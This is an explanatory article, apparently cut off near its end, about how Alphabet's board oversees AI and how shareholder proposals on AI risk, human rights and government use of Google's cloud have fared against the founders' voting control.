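# Alphabet's board oversight of AI and shareholder votes on AI risk

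## Who controls the vote, and how a proposal reaches the ballot

Alphabet Inc. is the parent company of Google and one of the world's leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Its shares are publicly traded, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a little more than half of the shareholder votes. Other investors put requests to the board at the annual meeting each June. Since 2023, some of those requests have concerned which directors should oversee AI, how AI affects human rights, and what the company does about AI-generated falsehoods and its models' training data. The board has opposed these AI requests, and none has passed.

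A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee it. The board appoints the chief executive and leaves daily operations to managers. Alphabet's board has ten members, including Page, Brin and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and it delegates some of its work to committees.

Few shareholders attend an annual meeting. Most authorise someone else, called a proxy, to vote their shares as they instruct. The company therefore sends shareholders a proxy statement before the meeting, with the proposals, the board's replies and facts about the directors. A resolution in it that comes from a shareholder is called a shareholder proposal. The AI proposals at Alphabet are requests, so they would not bind the board even if they won a majority. A shareholder who believes that directors or officers have harmed the company can also bring a derivative suit, which is a lawsuit against them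 on the company's behalf. A court decides the suit, so the founders cannot defeat it simply by outvoting other shareholders.

### Three classes of share

Alphabet has three classes of shares, which differ mainly in voting rights. Class A and Class C shares trade on the stock market, while the founders hold most of the Class B shares, which do not. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) gives the numbers for 6 April 2026, the date that determined who could vote that year.

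| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Part of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.82 billion | 1 | 41.1% |
| B | 0.84 billion | 10 | 58.9% |
| C | 5.46 billion | 0 | 0% |

On that date Page held 27.4% of the voting power and Brin 25.3%. The fourteen directors and executive officers together held 54.3%, nearly all of it Page's and Brin's. The only outside investor in Alphabet's ownership table is the fund manager BlackRock, which had 2.5% according to a 2024 filing. Its rival Vanguard would have had about 3.5%, but since a reorganisation in January 2026 its subsidiaries have reported their holdings separately, and Alphabet does not know what each owns.

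The founders' share of the vote has changed little in recent years. Investors who want to abolish the ten-vote shares put it at 52%, citing Alphabet's annual report for 2024, and by April 2026 it was 52.7%. Page and Brin hold that majority with about 11% of the voting shares, or 6% of all shares.

### What it takes to pass

A proposal passes if it wins a majority of the voting power present at the meeting, in person or by proxy, with Class A and Class B counted together. An abstention counts as a vote against. Broker non-votes, which arise when a broker holds shares for a client who has given no instructions, do not count.

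Shareholders cast about 12.37 billion votes on each shareholder proposal at the meeting of 5 June 2026, so a majority was about 6.19 billion. The total comes from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis that takes its counts from the Form 8-K, the official report of the results, which Alphabet filed on 11 June. Page and Brin held 7.48 billion votes. If both of them vote against a proposal, it can get at most 4.89 billion votes, or 39.5% of the total, which is 1.3 billion short of a majority. Even if every share had been voted, the other shareholders would have had only 6.70 billion of 14.18 billion votes, or 47%.

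Neither founder has a majority alone. If Page backed a proposal and Brin opposed it, it would need about 47% of the other shareholders' votes to pass, or about 53% if the founders' positions were reversed. To pass a proposal, a filer therefore has to persuade at least one founder. Without either, the filer can only show the board how many other investors agree.

### Estimating what outside shareholders want

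Alphabet doesn't split its published vote totals by share class, so the way outside investors voted has to be estimated. The 2026 proposal on equal voting is a good example for learning the method. The pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management was the lead filer, meaning it submitted the proposal and spoke for the co-filer, Mercy Investment Services. They asked the board to take steps towards one vote per share, phasing out unequal voting over seven years or another period the board could justify.

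The proposal got 3,847 million votes for and 8,503 million against, with a small number of abstentions. Support was 31.10% as a share of votes for, against and abstaining.

The estimate assumes that insiders voted all their shares against the proposal. Their votes are then subtracted from the total, and the votes in favor stay the same. The result depends on who counts as an insider.

- Without any Class B votes: 3,847 ÷ (12,370 − 8,358) = 3,847 ÷ 4,012, or about 96%.
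- Without the votes of directors and executive officers only: 3,847 ÷ (12,370 − 7,706) = 3,847 ÷ 4,664, or about 82%.

The gap comes from about 65 million Class B shares, carrying 654 million votes, whose owners are neither directors nor executive officers. The vendor's analysis excludes all Class B shares throughout, which treats these owners as insiders. Its figures for outside support are therefore higher than figures that exclude only shares held by directors and executive officers.

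Both results are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that the insiders voted against the proposal. If an insider did not vote, outsiders cast more votes than the calculation allows for, so their real percentage of support was lower. If an insider voted for the proposal, fewer of the 3,847 million votes in favor came from outsiders, and their real support was again lower.

The vote totals partly support the assumption for Page. He held 3,891 million votes, more than the proposal received from all shareholders, so he cannot have voted his whole holding in favour. Brin could have cast all 3,589 million of his votes in favour, but then only 258 million votes for the proposal would have come from anyone else. That is hard to believe, because the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large investors, has long recommended some version of the reform. Each founder's vote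 is confidential, so the assumption remains an inference, though a strong one.

Support for equal voting has hardly changed over time. Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) reports 3,943 million votes for an equal-voting proposal and 8,867 million against, or 30.7% support. The vendor's analysis gives 30.63% for 2025, and the filers put outside support that year at 98% by leaving out Class B. Support has little room to grow without Class B votes, since a proposal backed by every Class A vote cast in 2026 and no Class B vote would have reached only about 32%. The same limit applies to the AI proposals, whose published percentages look small partly because insiders hold most of the votes in the total.

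The board argues that the share structure provides stability. In its reply to the 2026 proposal, it recalled that when Google first sold shares to the public in 2004, the founders' letter promised a company built for the long run. The board said the structure "insulates us from short-term pressures" and lets management make large investments that take years to pay off, such as its current ones in AI. It also pointed to checks on management: a chair independent of the company's executives, key committees made up entirely of independent directors, and annual elections for every seat.

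The growth the board cites is real, but it does not show how Alphabet would have done with equal votes. The argument from independent directors is weaker, because shareholders elect those directors on the same ballot, where Page and Brin hold the same majority. The chair, John Hennessy, won 85% of the vote in 2026, but the vendor estimates that he won 54% when Class B shares are excluded.

### Rule 14a-8

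Shareholders rely on Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, to get a proposal into Alphabet's proxy statement. The Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) traces the rule to 1942. State law, as the SEC read it, let shareholders raise certain matters at a meeting. Once nearly everyone voted by proxy, a company misled its investors if it knew of such a proposal and left it out of its mailing, so the SEC required companies to include these proposals.

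Whether a proposal appears in the proxy statement greatly affects its vote count. At the 2023 meeting, someone presented a proposal on executives' stock awards that was not in the statement. It received 8,959 votes for and 12,831,776,477 against, which together exactly equal the votes cast on the proposals that were in the statement. Shareholders who return a proxy give the company's representatives discretion over any extra business that comes up, which almost certainly explains the 12.8 billion votes against.

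To use the rule, an investor must have held at least $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. The stock must carry a vote on the proposal, so Class C shares, which Alphabet grants to employees, do not count. The SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020) bars investors from pooling their holdings to reach a threshold, and bars anyone from submitting more than one proposal for the same meeting, even on behalf of different clients. The proposal and its supporting statement may not exceed 500 words combined. The filer must also offer to meet with the company.

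The company can still exclude a proposal on any of thirteen substantive grounds. The most contested is "ordinary business", which lets it exclude proposals about day-to-day management. Such a proposal may be allowed if it raises a significant policy issue, and since February 2025 SEC staff have asked whether the issue is significant for the particular company. Even then, the company may exclude the proposal if it micromanages, for instance by prescribing a method or a timetable. Proposals that ask a company to consider or evaluate something generally avoid this objection, which is probably one reason so many AI proposals ask for a report and so few ask for a change to a product.

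A company may also leave out a proposal if shareholders have voted on substantially the same subject within the past five years, the latest vote was within the past three, and support at that vote was too low. The support required rises with each attempt. Proxy Preview's *Contesting Proposals at the SEC*, a guide for investors, gives the percentages and notes that they count only votes for and against. At Alphabet that count includes insiders' votes, so a proposal needs much more support from other shareholders to reach the threshold. The last column of the table shows how much it would need at the 2026 turnout if all directors and officers voted against it.

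| Votes on the subject in five years | Support needed at the latest vote | Outside support this requires at Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | about 13% |
| Two | 15% | about 40% |
| Three or more | 25% | about 66% |

The equal voting proposal has enough support to clear every resubmission threshold. The proposal on oversight of AI training data got about 12% in both 2025 and 2026, short of the 15% it needs after two votes, so Alphabet may omit it in 2027. The vendor's analysis lists this proposal as eligible to return, but it uses the wrong thresholds. The 2026 proposal to write AI into a committee's charter got under 4%, which is below even the lowest threshold.

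### The regulator steps back

For decades SEC staff informally settled disputes over whether a company could exclude a shareholder proposal. The company had to notify the SEC at least 80 days before it filed its proxy statement, and it usually asked at the same time for a no-action letter, in which the staff state that they will not recommend enforcement if the company leaves the proposal out. These letters are not binding, but most companies and shareholders treated them as final.

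In November 2025 the staff largely gave up this role for the 2025–2026 season, citing the backlog after a long government shutdown and the extensive existing guidance, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company now needed only to declare that it had a "reasonable basis" for excluding a proposal, and the staff would reply that they did not object. The staff would still review whether a proposal is a proper subject for shareholders under state law, but nothing else. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had already indicated his preferred answer to that question in October 2025, when he expressed doubt that Delaware law, under which Alphabet and most other large US companies operate, gives shareholders any right to make non-binding proposals. By some estimates about 98% of proposals are non-binding.

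An investor can still sue a company that leaves out its proposal, and the company then has to justify the exclusion. But a lawsuit costs far more than a letter to the SEC. Despite the new freedom to exclude proposals, Alphabet put ten shareholder proposals on its ballot in 2026, compared with twelve the year before.

On 16 September 2026 the SEC went further and proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, leaving state law and each company's governing documents to decide how a proposal reaches the ballot. In its summary of the plan, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC argues mainly that the rule exceeds the authority Congress gave the agency. It also gives policy reasons: the original justifications have not held up or matter less today, the rule forces the SEC to pass judgment on state law, and a federal rule has kept states and companies from working out their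 own arrangements.

A companion change would give companies more discretion to vote their shareholders' proxies on proposals that shareholders raise at the meeting itself, unless a shareholder opted out. At Alphabet, results like the 8,959 votes of 2023 could then become normal, and no one could estimate what outside investors thought.

Investor groups began to object before the SEC had published the text. As You Sow (2026), which files proposals on behalf of shareholders, condemned the plan on 1 September as the end of 83 years of federal protection for investors who want to raise concerns about corporate risk. SOC Investment Group, which campaigns on labour rights and had a proposal on Alphabet's 2026 ballot, also wrote to oppose the plan.

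Defenders of the rule can point to the decline of staggered boards, where only some of the directors face election each year. The share of S&P 500 companies with such boards fell from 61% in 2002 to 12% in 2022, after years of shareholder proposals against them. Critics reply that many proposals now pursue political causes and distract management at other shareholders' expense. But the defenders' best examples come from campaigns in which proposals often won majorities, which cannot happen at Alphabet while both founders object. There, the rule mainly gives shareholders a public count of dissenting votes and a written answer from the board.

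The SEC allowed comments for 60 days after the plan's publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so the comment period cannot have closed before mid-November. On 1 December, the shareholder advocate McRitchie (2026) published talking points in *Lobby Day* for investors planning to ask Congress to oppose the rescission. Alphabet must receive proposals for its 2027 proxy statement by 25 December 2026.

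## Which part of the board is responsible for AI

Alphabet's full board oversees AI strategy but leaves many of the resulting risks to two committees. The charters in which the board sets out these committees' responsibilities do not mention AI. This arrangement dates from October 2025. Before then, a single committee handled most of the company's risks. In 2023 shareholders proposed an outside review of that committee, and in 2024 they proposed adding AI to its charter.

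### One committee for most risks

In 2020 the board expanded the responsibilities of its Audit Committee, which until then had mainly dealt with accounts and auditors. Alphabet (2021) told shareholders about the change and the committee's new name, the Audit and Compliance Committee, in the next proxy statement. The new charter added civil and human rights to the committee's work. By 2023 the committee's list of major risks also included data privacy, competition, sustainability and the company's reputation, but not AI.

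The committee nevertheless dealt with AI. Alphabet's *Notice of 2024 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2024) says the full board and the committee share oversight of AI, with senior managers reporting regularly to both. The board could point to a firmer basis for the committee's responsibility for human rights, which it told shareholders was "specifically codified" in the charter. It used this to argue against a proposal on targeted advertising.

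### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

The 2023 proposal concerned the committee's performance. Harrington Investments, a Californian firm, filed it jointly with Aviva Investors, Nordea Asset Management and an individual shareholder, Mary Hawkins. They asked the board to commission an independent assessment of the committee's role in overseeing "material risks to public well-being" (Investor Alliance for Human Rights, 2023).

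AI was a small part of their case. Harrington Investments (2023) put antitrust litigation first in a letter to shareholders, followed by lawsuits over privacy and the money that disinformation sites earned from Google's advertising. On AI, the letter cited a White House blueprint for protecting the public, Pichai's warning about deepfake videos, and an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. The resolution also accused Google of forcing out researchers who had raised concerns about racial bias in AI and about the testing of a chatbot.

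The board replied that the committee had met nine times in 2022, already considered AI risks and had the experience it needed. It said an outside assessment might distract the directors and would not bring "appreciably better direction or performance". Harrington answered that nobody had questioned the directors' skills, and that the reviewers would mostly read papers the committee already had. This is a reasonable answer to the concern about distraction. But the filers could only list Alphabet's legal troubles. They could not show what the committee had done about them because its discussions are private, which was also why they wanted a review.

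The proposal got 1,070 million votes for and 11,723 million against, or 8.3% support. Five investment firms had announced that they would vote for it, according to *Performance Review of Audit and Compliance Committee at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a page run by the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment. One of them, Anima, said an assessment would tell shareholders more about how the company was managing its risks.

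In 2024 the Trillium ESG Global Equity Fund and its co-filers, including two communities of Benedictine sisters, proposed amending the charter to make the committee responsible for overseeing Alphabet's AI activities and for ensuring that managers fully carried out the AI Principles. Google had published these principles in 2018 as commitments on matters such as safety, bias and privacy.

Trillium cited press reports as evidence that Google was not living up to the principles. One described a project to build AI tools that would give users life advice. Another described how Bard (later renamed Gemini) behaved erratically after Google connected the chatbot to users' email and documents. Trillium also said it was unclear how the board resolved conflicts between the principles and Alphabet's financial goals.

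Alphabet answered that the charter's broad risk categories already covered AI, which could affect any of them. The board added that whether the charter mentioned an issue did not indicate how much attention the committee gave it. That is true, but it is hard to reconcile with the board's argument on human rights a few pages later, which cited the charter's mention of the issue to reassure shareholders. The proposal got 7.40% of the vote, according to PRI.

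### The antitrust settlement

In 2023, Harrington suggested, among other remedies, handing more risk issues to a separate board committee. Alphabet created such a committee two years later, but it did so to settle a lawsuit.

The case was a derivative suit in which shareholders alleged that the board had breached its duties by allowing "systematic anticompetitive behavior" in search, advertising and Google Play, the company's app store. The suit followed antitrust action by the US Justice Department, state attorneys general and European regulators. The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian investor group, summarises the case and the settlement in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), a letter to shareholders.

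In a settlement, Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to divide oversight of regulatory risk and compliance between the Audit Committee and a new Risk and Compliance Committee. The $500 million is total compliance spending, so it can include money Alphabet would have spent anyway. It averages $50 million a year, compared with net income of $132 billion in 2025. Judge Rita Lin, who had to approve the settlement, raised questions about the money and the committee. The final judgment came on 22 October 2025.

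On the same day, the board adopted the new committee's charter and revised the charter of the Audit Committee, which went back to its old name. When the chair, John Hennessy, introduced the new committee in his 2026 letter to shareholders, he presented it as a reflection of the board's "commitment to robust oversight" and did not mention the suit. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, the data vendor's analysis, credits the committee to the 2026 proposal on AI oversight. This cannot be right, because the text of that proposal discusses the October changes and so was written after them.

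Neither new charter mentions civil and human rights, competition or sustainability, all of which were on the old list. Data privacy, also on that list, is now among the full board's own responsibilities. The board replaced the list with a few broad categories and did not single out human rights for removal. However, it dropped wording that it had cited to shareholders as evidence of good oversight eighteen months earlier.

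### Who does what now

Alphabet set out the new division of work in its 2026 proxy statement, partly in reply to that year's AI proposal.

| Body | Part in overseeing AI | Members | Meetings in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | AI strategy, and final responsibility for all risks | All ten directors | 8 |
| Risk and Compliance Committee | Legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, including AI-related ones "as needed" | Roger Ferguson (chair), Marty Chávez, Robin Washington | 1 |
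| Audit Committee | Financial risks, and the reliability and capacity of infrastructure | The same three | 13 |
| Compensation Committee | Leadership development, including AI talent | Robin Washington (chair), John Doerr, Ram Shriram | 5 |

The Audit Committee's role matters because AI depends on data centres. Alphabet's capital spending, most of it on technical infrastructure, rose from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025. The committee would handle a failure of data-centre capacity or reliability, while harm to users from a chatbot would more naturally go to the Risk and Compliance Committee.

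The new committee met only once in 2025, but this is weak evidence about its diligence because it had existed for only ten weeks. Its charter requires at least four meetings a year. The overlap in membership matters more. The settlement gave risk and compliance a separate agenda and separate meetings, but the board appointed no additional directors to do the work. Ferguson, Chávez and Washington had already made up the old committee, and they still have to attend the Audit Committee's thirteen meetings.

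It is also unclear how much responsibility the new committee has for AI. The charter on Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* page excludes any matter that the board or another committee oversees directly, and the board says the full board oversees AI risks effectively. Read literally, the charter could therefore leave the committee with no responsibility for AI. The board evidently reads it differently, since it says the committee helps with AI-related risks "as needed". This is weaker than the board's 2024 statement that the old committee regularly received reports on AI.

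### How information reaches the directors

Managers assess risks across the company every year, which is meant to show the board and its committees the most serious ones. The full board regularly discusses AI strategy at its meetings. The Risk and Compliance Committee receives reports from managers "as necessary or appropriate" and can ask for any information it reasonably needs. Managers responsible for risk and compliance can contact the committee directly at any time. The committee reports to the full board when it considers this necessary or when the board asks.

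The committee also reviews what Alphabet tells investors about risk in its annual report and proxy statement. It can investigate any matter, with full access to the company's records and employees, and can hire outside advisers without managers' permission. Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter* gives the Audit Committee the same powers. The directors can therefore examine an AI problem closely, but the charters have no rule that certain AI problems must be brought to them.

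The February 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework of Google DeepMind, Alphabet's main AI laboratory, gives no specific role to Alphabet's board. The framework describes capabilities that could make a model dangerous, such as substantial help with a cyberattack, and what the company should do as a model approaches them. It provides for "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to approve the response plan, and its examples are internal councils, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council.

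Kent Walker, Alphabet's chief legal officer, links these councils to the directors. He co-chairs the Trust & Compliance Council, oversees the teams that handle responsible AI development, legal matters and compliance, and meets privately with the Risk and Compliance Committee when appropriate. A serious warning about a model could well reach the directors through him, but that would depend on a manager's judgement. In its reply to the 2026 proposal on AI oversight, the board cited the AI Principles, its annual report on responsible AI and the technical reports on its models, but not the Frontier Safety Framework.

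### The 2026 proposal

SHARE filed that proposal for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada. It asked the board to amend the Audit Committee's charter so that the committee would formally oversee both the responsible development and deployment of AI and AI-related risks to the human rights of users and others. The committee would also discuss significant matters with the full board, including AI strategy, regulation and whether the company was following its own AI policies.

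SHARE mainly argued that the October changes had left a gap in accountability. Alphabet had removed the human rights wording just as it was investing more in AI, and had made no committee formally responsible for the risks. SHARE said shareholders first learned how the board divided AI oversight from the board's reply to the proposal. It argued that such a reply was no substitute for a charter, and that spreading the work over three committees made it harder to hold anyone responsible. In its view, shareholders could not be sure that directors systematically monitored AI's effects on human rights or that there was a set process for reporting serious problems to the board.

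SHARE cited Google's 2025 decision to drop from its AI Principles a commitment not to pursue certain uses of AI, including weapons. SHARE argued that without a committee in charge of AI, shareholders could not tell whether the board had known about the change or how it planned to handle the risks. The example is a good one because such a decision involves both strategy and human rights, so under the present division it could go to the full board, the Risk and Compliance Committee, or both.

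SHARE's other example was weaker. The proposal presented the derivative settlement as a warning of what poor AI governance might lead to, but the suit was about competition. Competition was already on the old committee's list of risks by 2023, two years before the settlement. The case gives little reason to think that naming a risk in a charter is enough to control it, though it does not prove that such lists are useless, since some of the alleged conduct may be older than the list.

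SHARE's stronger argument is its comparison with other companies. It cited Microsoft and Meta, which have written AI oversight into the charters of board committees, and Accenture, whose audit committee reviews AI among other risks. It also pointed to guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that recommends board committees for AI risk, and quoted a survey that found 63% of S&P 100 companies had assigned AI oversight to a specific committee. Alphabet is unusual for a large company, and more so for one that develops AI itself. But the committees at Microsoft and Meta are not audit committees, so their example supports assigning AI oversight to a specific committee but doesn't show which committee it should be.

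Alphabet replied that AI was too central to the business to belong to one committee. It said the full board discussed AI regularly and extensively, so every director shared the responsibility. AI could also raise problems of privacy, competition, child welfare, human rights and much else, and the board argued that broad charters let the committees be "nimble and flexible" as those risks changed. It had used the same phrase against Trillium's proposal in 2024. The board also said its directors' technical and scientific knowledge made a change to the charter unnecessary.

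There are sound reasons to keep strategy with the full board, and the proposal would have allowed that. It asked the committee to discuss important AI matters with the full board, not to decide them alone. SHARE also argued, plausibly, that a charter can name AI and still leave a committee free to take up other risks. The Audit Committee's charter already lists many specific duties and lets the committee add others when appropriate.

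Another problem with the argument from expertise is that it relies on the founders, Page and Brin, and the chief executive, Pichai, the three directors the board does not count as independent. Pichai runs the company whose AI work the board is supposed to oversee. The risk committees consist only of independent directors, so giving one of them clear responsibility for AI would require directors other than these three to form a view first. Oversight by the full board draws on the three directors' knowledge of AI but is somewhat less independent.

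### Why so few shareholders supported it

The proposal received 461 million votes for and 11.863 billion against, or 3.73% support. Estimated support among outside shareholders was about 10%, or 11.5% by the vendor's method.

That was much lower than in earlier years. If insiders cast the same proportion of the votes then as in 2026, outside support was about 22% for the 2023 review of the committee and 20% for Trillium's 2024 proposal. Yet the case for changing the charter had arguably grown stronger since then, because the board had removed the human rights wording.

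Part of the fall probably reflects a wider decline in support for AI proposals. Average support for them at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta dropped from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Glass Lewis is a proxy adviser, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. It took the low vote at Alphabet as a sign that investors are reluctant to overrule a board on how it organises itself unless a filer identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. It also suggested that some investors worry about overloading audit committees.

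The second explanation fits the details well. By 2026 the Audit Committee dealt with finance and infrastructure, while legal, policy and reputational risks had moved to the Risk and Compliance Committee. SHARE still asked for the Audit Committee to oversee AI and human rights. An investor who agreed that some committee should be responsible could still think this was the wrong one. Because the same three directors sat on both committees, the choice would not have changed who did the work, but it would have added AI to the busier committee's agenda.

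This would also help explain why the proposal won so little support compared with a survey SHARE cited. In that 2026 Glass Lewis survey, almost half of US investors wanted a committee charter or similar document to set out the board's oversight of AI, but only about a tenth of outside votes at Alphabet went to a proposal for exactly that. The figures are not directly comparable, because votes depend on how many shares an investor owns, and a few very large fund managers can outweigh many smaller investors. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many investors who accepted the principle opposed this version of it.

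SHARE may not be able to try another version soon, because support fell below the resubmission threshold and Alphabet can now exclude proposals on the subject for about three years. Alphabet could probably also exclude a proposal that named the Risk and Compliance Committee instead, since the rule depends on the subject rather than the exact request.

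## Proposals on human rights, from targeted advertising to government use of AI

From 2023 to 2025, SHARE asked Alphabet to publish an independent study of how Google's targeted advertising affects human rights. It acted for the same church pension plan in 2026, when it turned to the committee charter instead. Nearly half of outside shareholders seem to have supported the request for a study in its first two years. Zevin Asset Management, an investment firm in Boston, has led other human rights proposals, about governments that use Google's cloud and AI services. These have won far fewer votes, though Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed the 2026 proposal.

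### Targeted advertising

Targeted advertising uses data about people to decide which ads they see. Advertising brought in about 80% of Alphabet's revenue when SHARE first filed. SHARE asked for a human rights impact assessment, in which outside experts examine how a product affects or could affect people's rights. Alphabet would have had about a year to publish it and could have left out confidential information.

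Alphabet's *2023 Proxy Statement* (2023) names SHARE as the only filer that year. SHARE said the algorithms that decide who sees an ad often lead to discrimination. It also objected to third-party cookies, which let other companies track people across websites. Google had repeatedly postponed removing these cookies, and in 2022 it dropped a planned replacement because of privacy concerns. SHARE argued that an advertising system affecting billions of people deserved at least as much scrutiny as a tool for recognising celebrities' faces, for which Google had published a summary of an outside human rights assessment in 2019.

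The board replied that Google's rules already protected users. It said the rules barred employers, landlords and lenders from targeting or excluding people by gender, age, parental or marital status, or zip code, and barred all advertisers from personalising ads by race, religion, sexual orientation or disability. The board also cited the company's human rights programme, the Audit Committee's responsibility for human rights, and the Privacy Sandbox, Google's project to replace third-party cookies. It said improvements to the project addressed SHARE's main concerns.

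The last of these arguments soon failed. Google later abandoned its plan to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser, as another filer pointed out in Alphabet's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025). The board did not mention the Privacy Sandbox in its replies to SHARE in 2024 and 2025.

SHARE filed again with co-filers in 2024 and now called the advertising "AI-driven", though its first proposal had already been about algorithms. The board added that Google did not allow its generative AI tools to be used for ads in sensitive areas such as elections, jobs and housing. Alphabet's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) also cited a promise in the AI Principles not to build AI whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of human rights. Google removed that promise in February 2025. In its next reply, the board instead cited oversight and due diligence meant to align AI with those human rights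 principles.

By 2025 the Danish pension fund AkademikerPension and nine other shareholders had joined SHARE. In *Alphabet 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders Statement on Proposal Number 12*, the fund's investment chief, Schelde (2025), said shareholders had been raising the issue with Alphabet since 2021. The filers complained that Alphabet had announced more than 30 new advertising features and products in one quarter without making clear what human rights checks it had done.

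Shareholders would probably have learned something new from an assessment. Google's rules limit what advertisers can ask for, but they don't show what the algorithm does with an ad after Google accepts it. A job ad with no gender targeting could still reach mostly men if the system learns that men click on it more often. Google's annual Ads Safety Report would not reveal this, because it covers improper use of the advertising system. SHARE named no case in which Google's ads had discriminated, so its proposals did not show that the problem exists, but outside experts with access to the system could find out whether it does.

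The EU's Digital Services Act already requires Google to assess the risks its largest services pose to fundamental rights. The board cited those assessments against Zevin's proposal in 2026, and they would have been a better argument against SHARE's proposal than the ones it used, because they overlap with what SHARE wanted. However, Google carries them out itself, subject to an outside audit, and they cover only the EU.

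### Strong support, then a bar on returning

The table uses Alphabet's official count for 2023 and its *Form 8-K* (2025) for 2025. For 2024, PRI's *AI impact on Human Rights Assessment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* gives 18.56%, apparently excluding abstentions. On the same basis, the 2023 figure would be 18.02%, so support hardly changed between those two years. The 2024 vote count is estimated from PRI's percentage.

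| Year | Votes for | Support | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,281 million | 17.8% | about 47% |
| 2024 | about 2,300 million | about 18.5% | about 49% |
| 2025 | 1,784 million | 14.3% | about 38% |

The last column uses the same method as the estimates for the committee proposals of 2023 and 2024. Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2025) lists 860 million Class B shares in January 2025. Excluding all of them would put outside support that year at about 46%.

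Support fell in 2025 even though the proxy adviser Glass Lewis recommended voting for the assessment. This was the proposal's third vote in five years, so it needed 25% to be sure of a place on later ballots, and it got 14%. Alphabet can therefore exclude the subject until about the middle of 2028, although more than a third of outside shareholders apparently wanted the assessment. The 2026 ballot had no proposal on targeted advertising.

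### Governments as customers

In its first proposal, in 2025, Zevin asked for an independent report on how Alphabet checks whether customers use its products to harm human rights in conflict zones and other high-risk areas. The proposal gave five examples, including cloud data centres in Saudi Arabia, surveillance on the US border with Mexico, and the removal of YouTube videos at the Russian government's request. Glass Lewis recommended voting against it. It got 562 million votes, or 4.5% support overall and about 12% among outside shareholders.

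That was below the 5% a proposal needs on its first vote to qualify for resubmission, so Alphabet could have excluded a 2026 proposal on substantially the same subject. Zevin framed its next request around data, asking for a report on the risks to Alphabet from gaps in its control of customer and user data in Google Services (which includes Search and YouTube) and Google Cloud (which rents computing power and AI tools to other organisations). The report would cover how these gaps could help governments carry out surveillance, censorship, profiling and targeting. Alphabet put the proposal on the ballot under the title "data privacy".

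Zevin argues that ordinary cloud software for finding patterns in data or objects in images can help a government run a public service, but can also help it track dissidents or choose military targets. The main example is Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies cloud and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military. Google and Amazon won the contract in 2021. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) puts its value at $1.2 billion.

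Zevin Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026), a letter to other shareholders, cited a UN special rapporteur's report that Nimbus provided critical infrastructure when the Israeli military's own cloud failed, and press reports that Google expanded its services to the military during the war in Gaza. Zevin said these services could support AI-driven targeting decisions, but it did not show that Google's tools had chosen any target.

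Google's policy forbids cloud customers to violate other people's legal rights or to do anything that can cause death or serious harm. Zevin argued that Google may be unable to enforce this policy because, according to press reports, the Nimbus contract limits its ability to restrict what the government does. In the proposal, Zevin also objected to "alert mechanisms" in the contract, citing a *Guardian* report that Israel had demanded a secret signal from Google and Amazon to get around legal orders.

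Even where Google has the power to intervene, it may not know that it should, because a supplier may struggle to see how a government uses the tools once they are built into its own systems. Marcela Pinilla, Zevin's director of sustainable investing, told Nolan that investors wanted to know whether Google could detect misuse and would act on it.

Zevin Asset Management said Alphabet does not disclose which contracts go to the board or a committee for review, whether directors read risk assessments of particular deployments, or how they check that safeguards work. This criticism is the strongest part of the case because it does not depend on disputed facts about Nimbus. Zevin mistakenly directed some of its letter's criticism at the charter of the old Audit and Compliance Committee, but its point about AI also applies to the new charters.

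Zevin also argued that shareholders could lose money. It cited a French privacy fine of €50 million and a US jury's award of about $425 million against Google for collecting data after users had turned tracking off. Those losses came from Google's own handling of data, so they are weak evidence of what a government customer's conduct could cost. A threat by Iran's Revolutionary Guard against Google's sites in the Middle East, made during US military operations in Iran, is more relevant.

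### The AI Principles and the Pentagon

Zevin said a report had become more urgent because human rights wording had been removed from the committee charters and Google had revised its AI Principles in February 2025. SHARE also cited the revision, which replaced a list of uses Google would not pursue, including weapons and certain kinds of surveillance, with a general commitment to develop AI responsibly and within the law.

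The change makes Google's decisions harder for outsiders to check. Under the old list, an investor who learned of a contract could ask whether it fell into a forbidden category. In its 2025 reply to Zevin, the board described a different test, under which Google deploys AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". An investor cannot tell how Google weighs the two unless the company explains its reasoning.

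Google's work for the US military added to the pressure. In April 2026 hundreds of employees urged Pichai not to let the Pentagon use Google's AI for classified work. Google and other companies made AI deals with the Pentagon in the months before the shareholder meeting, and Nolan says these deals raised concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Joshua Brockwell of Azzad Asset Management, one of Zevin's allies, feared that such work would make it harder for Alphabet to recruit talented people.

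### What the board's reply left out

In its reply to the 2026 proposal, Alphabet said a risk council oversaw Google Cloud's own data policies and launch procedures, and that Google Cloud had safeguards against unlawful or excessive government requests for customers' data. Outside firms regularly verify its security and privacy controls. Google may not use its cloud customers' data for its own purposes, such as advertising, and it helps customers carry out their own data protection assessments.

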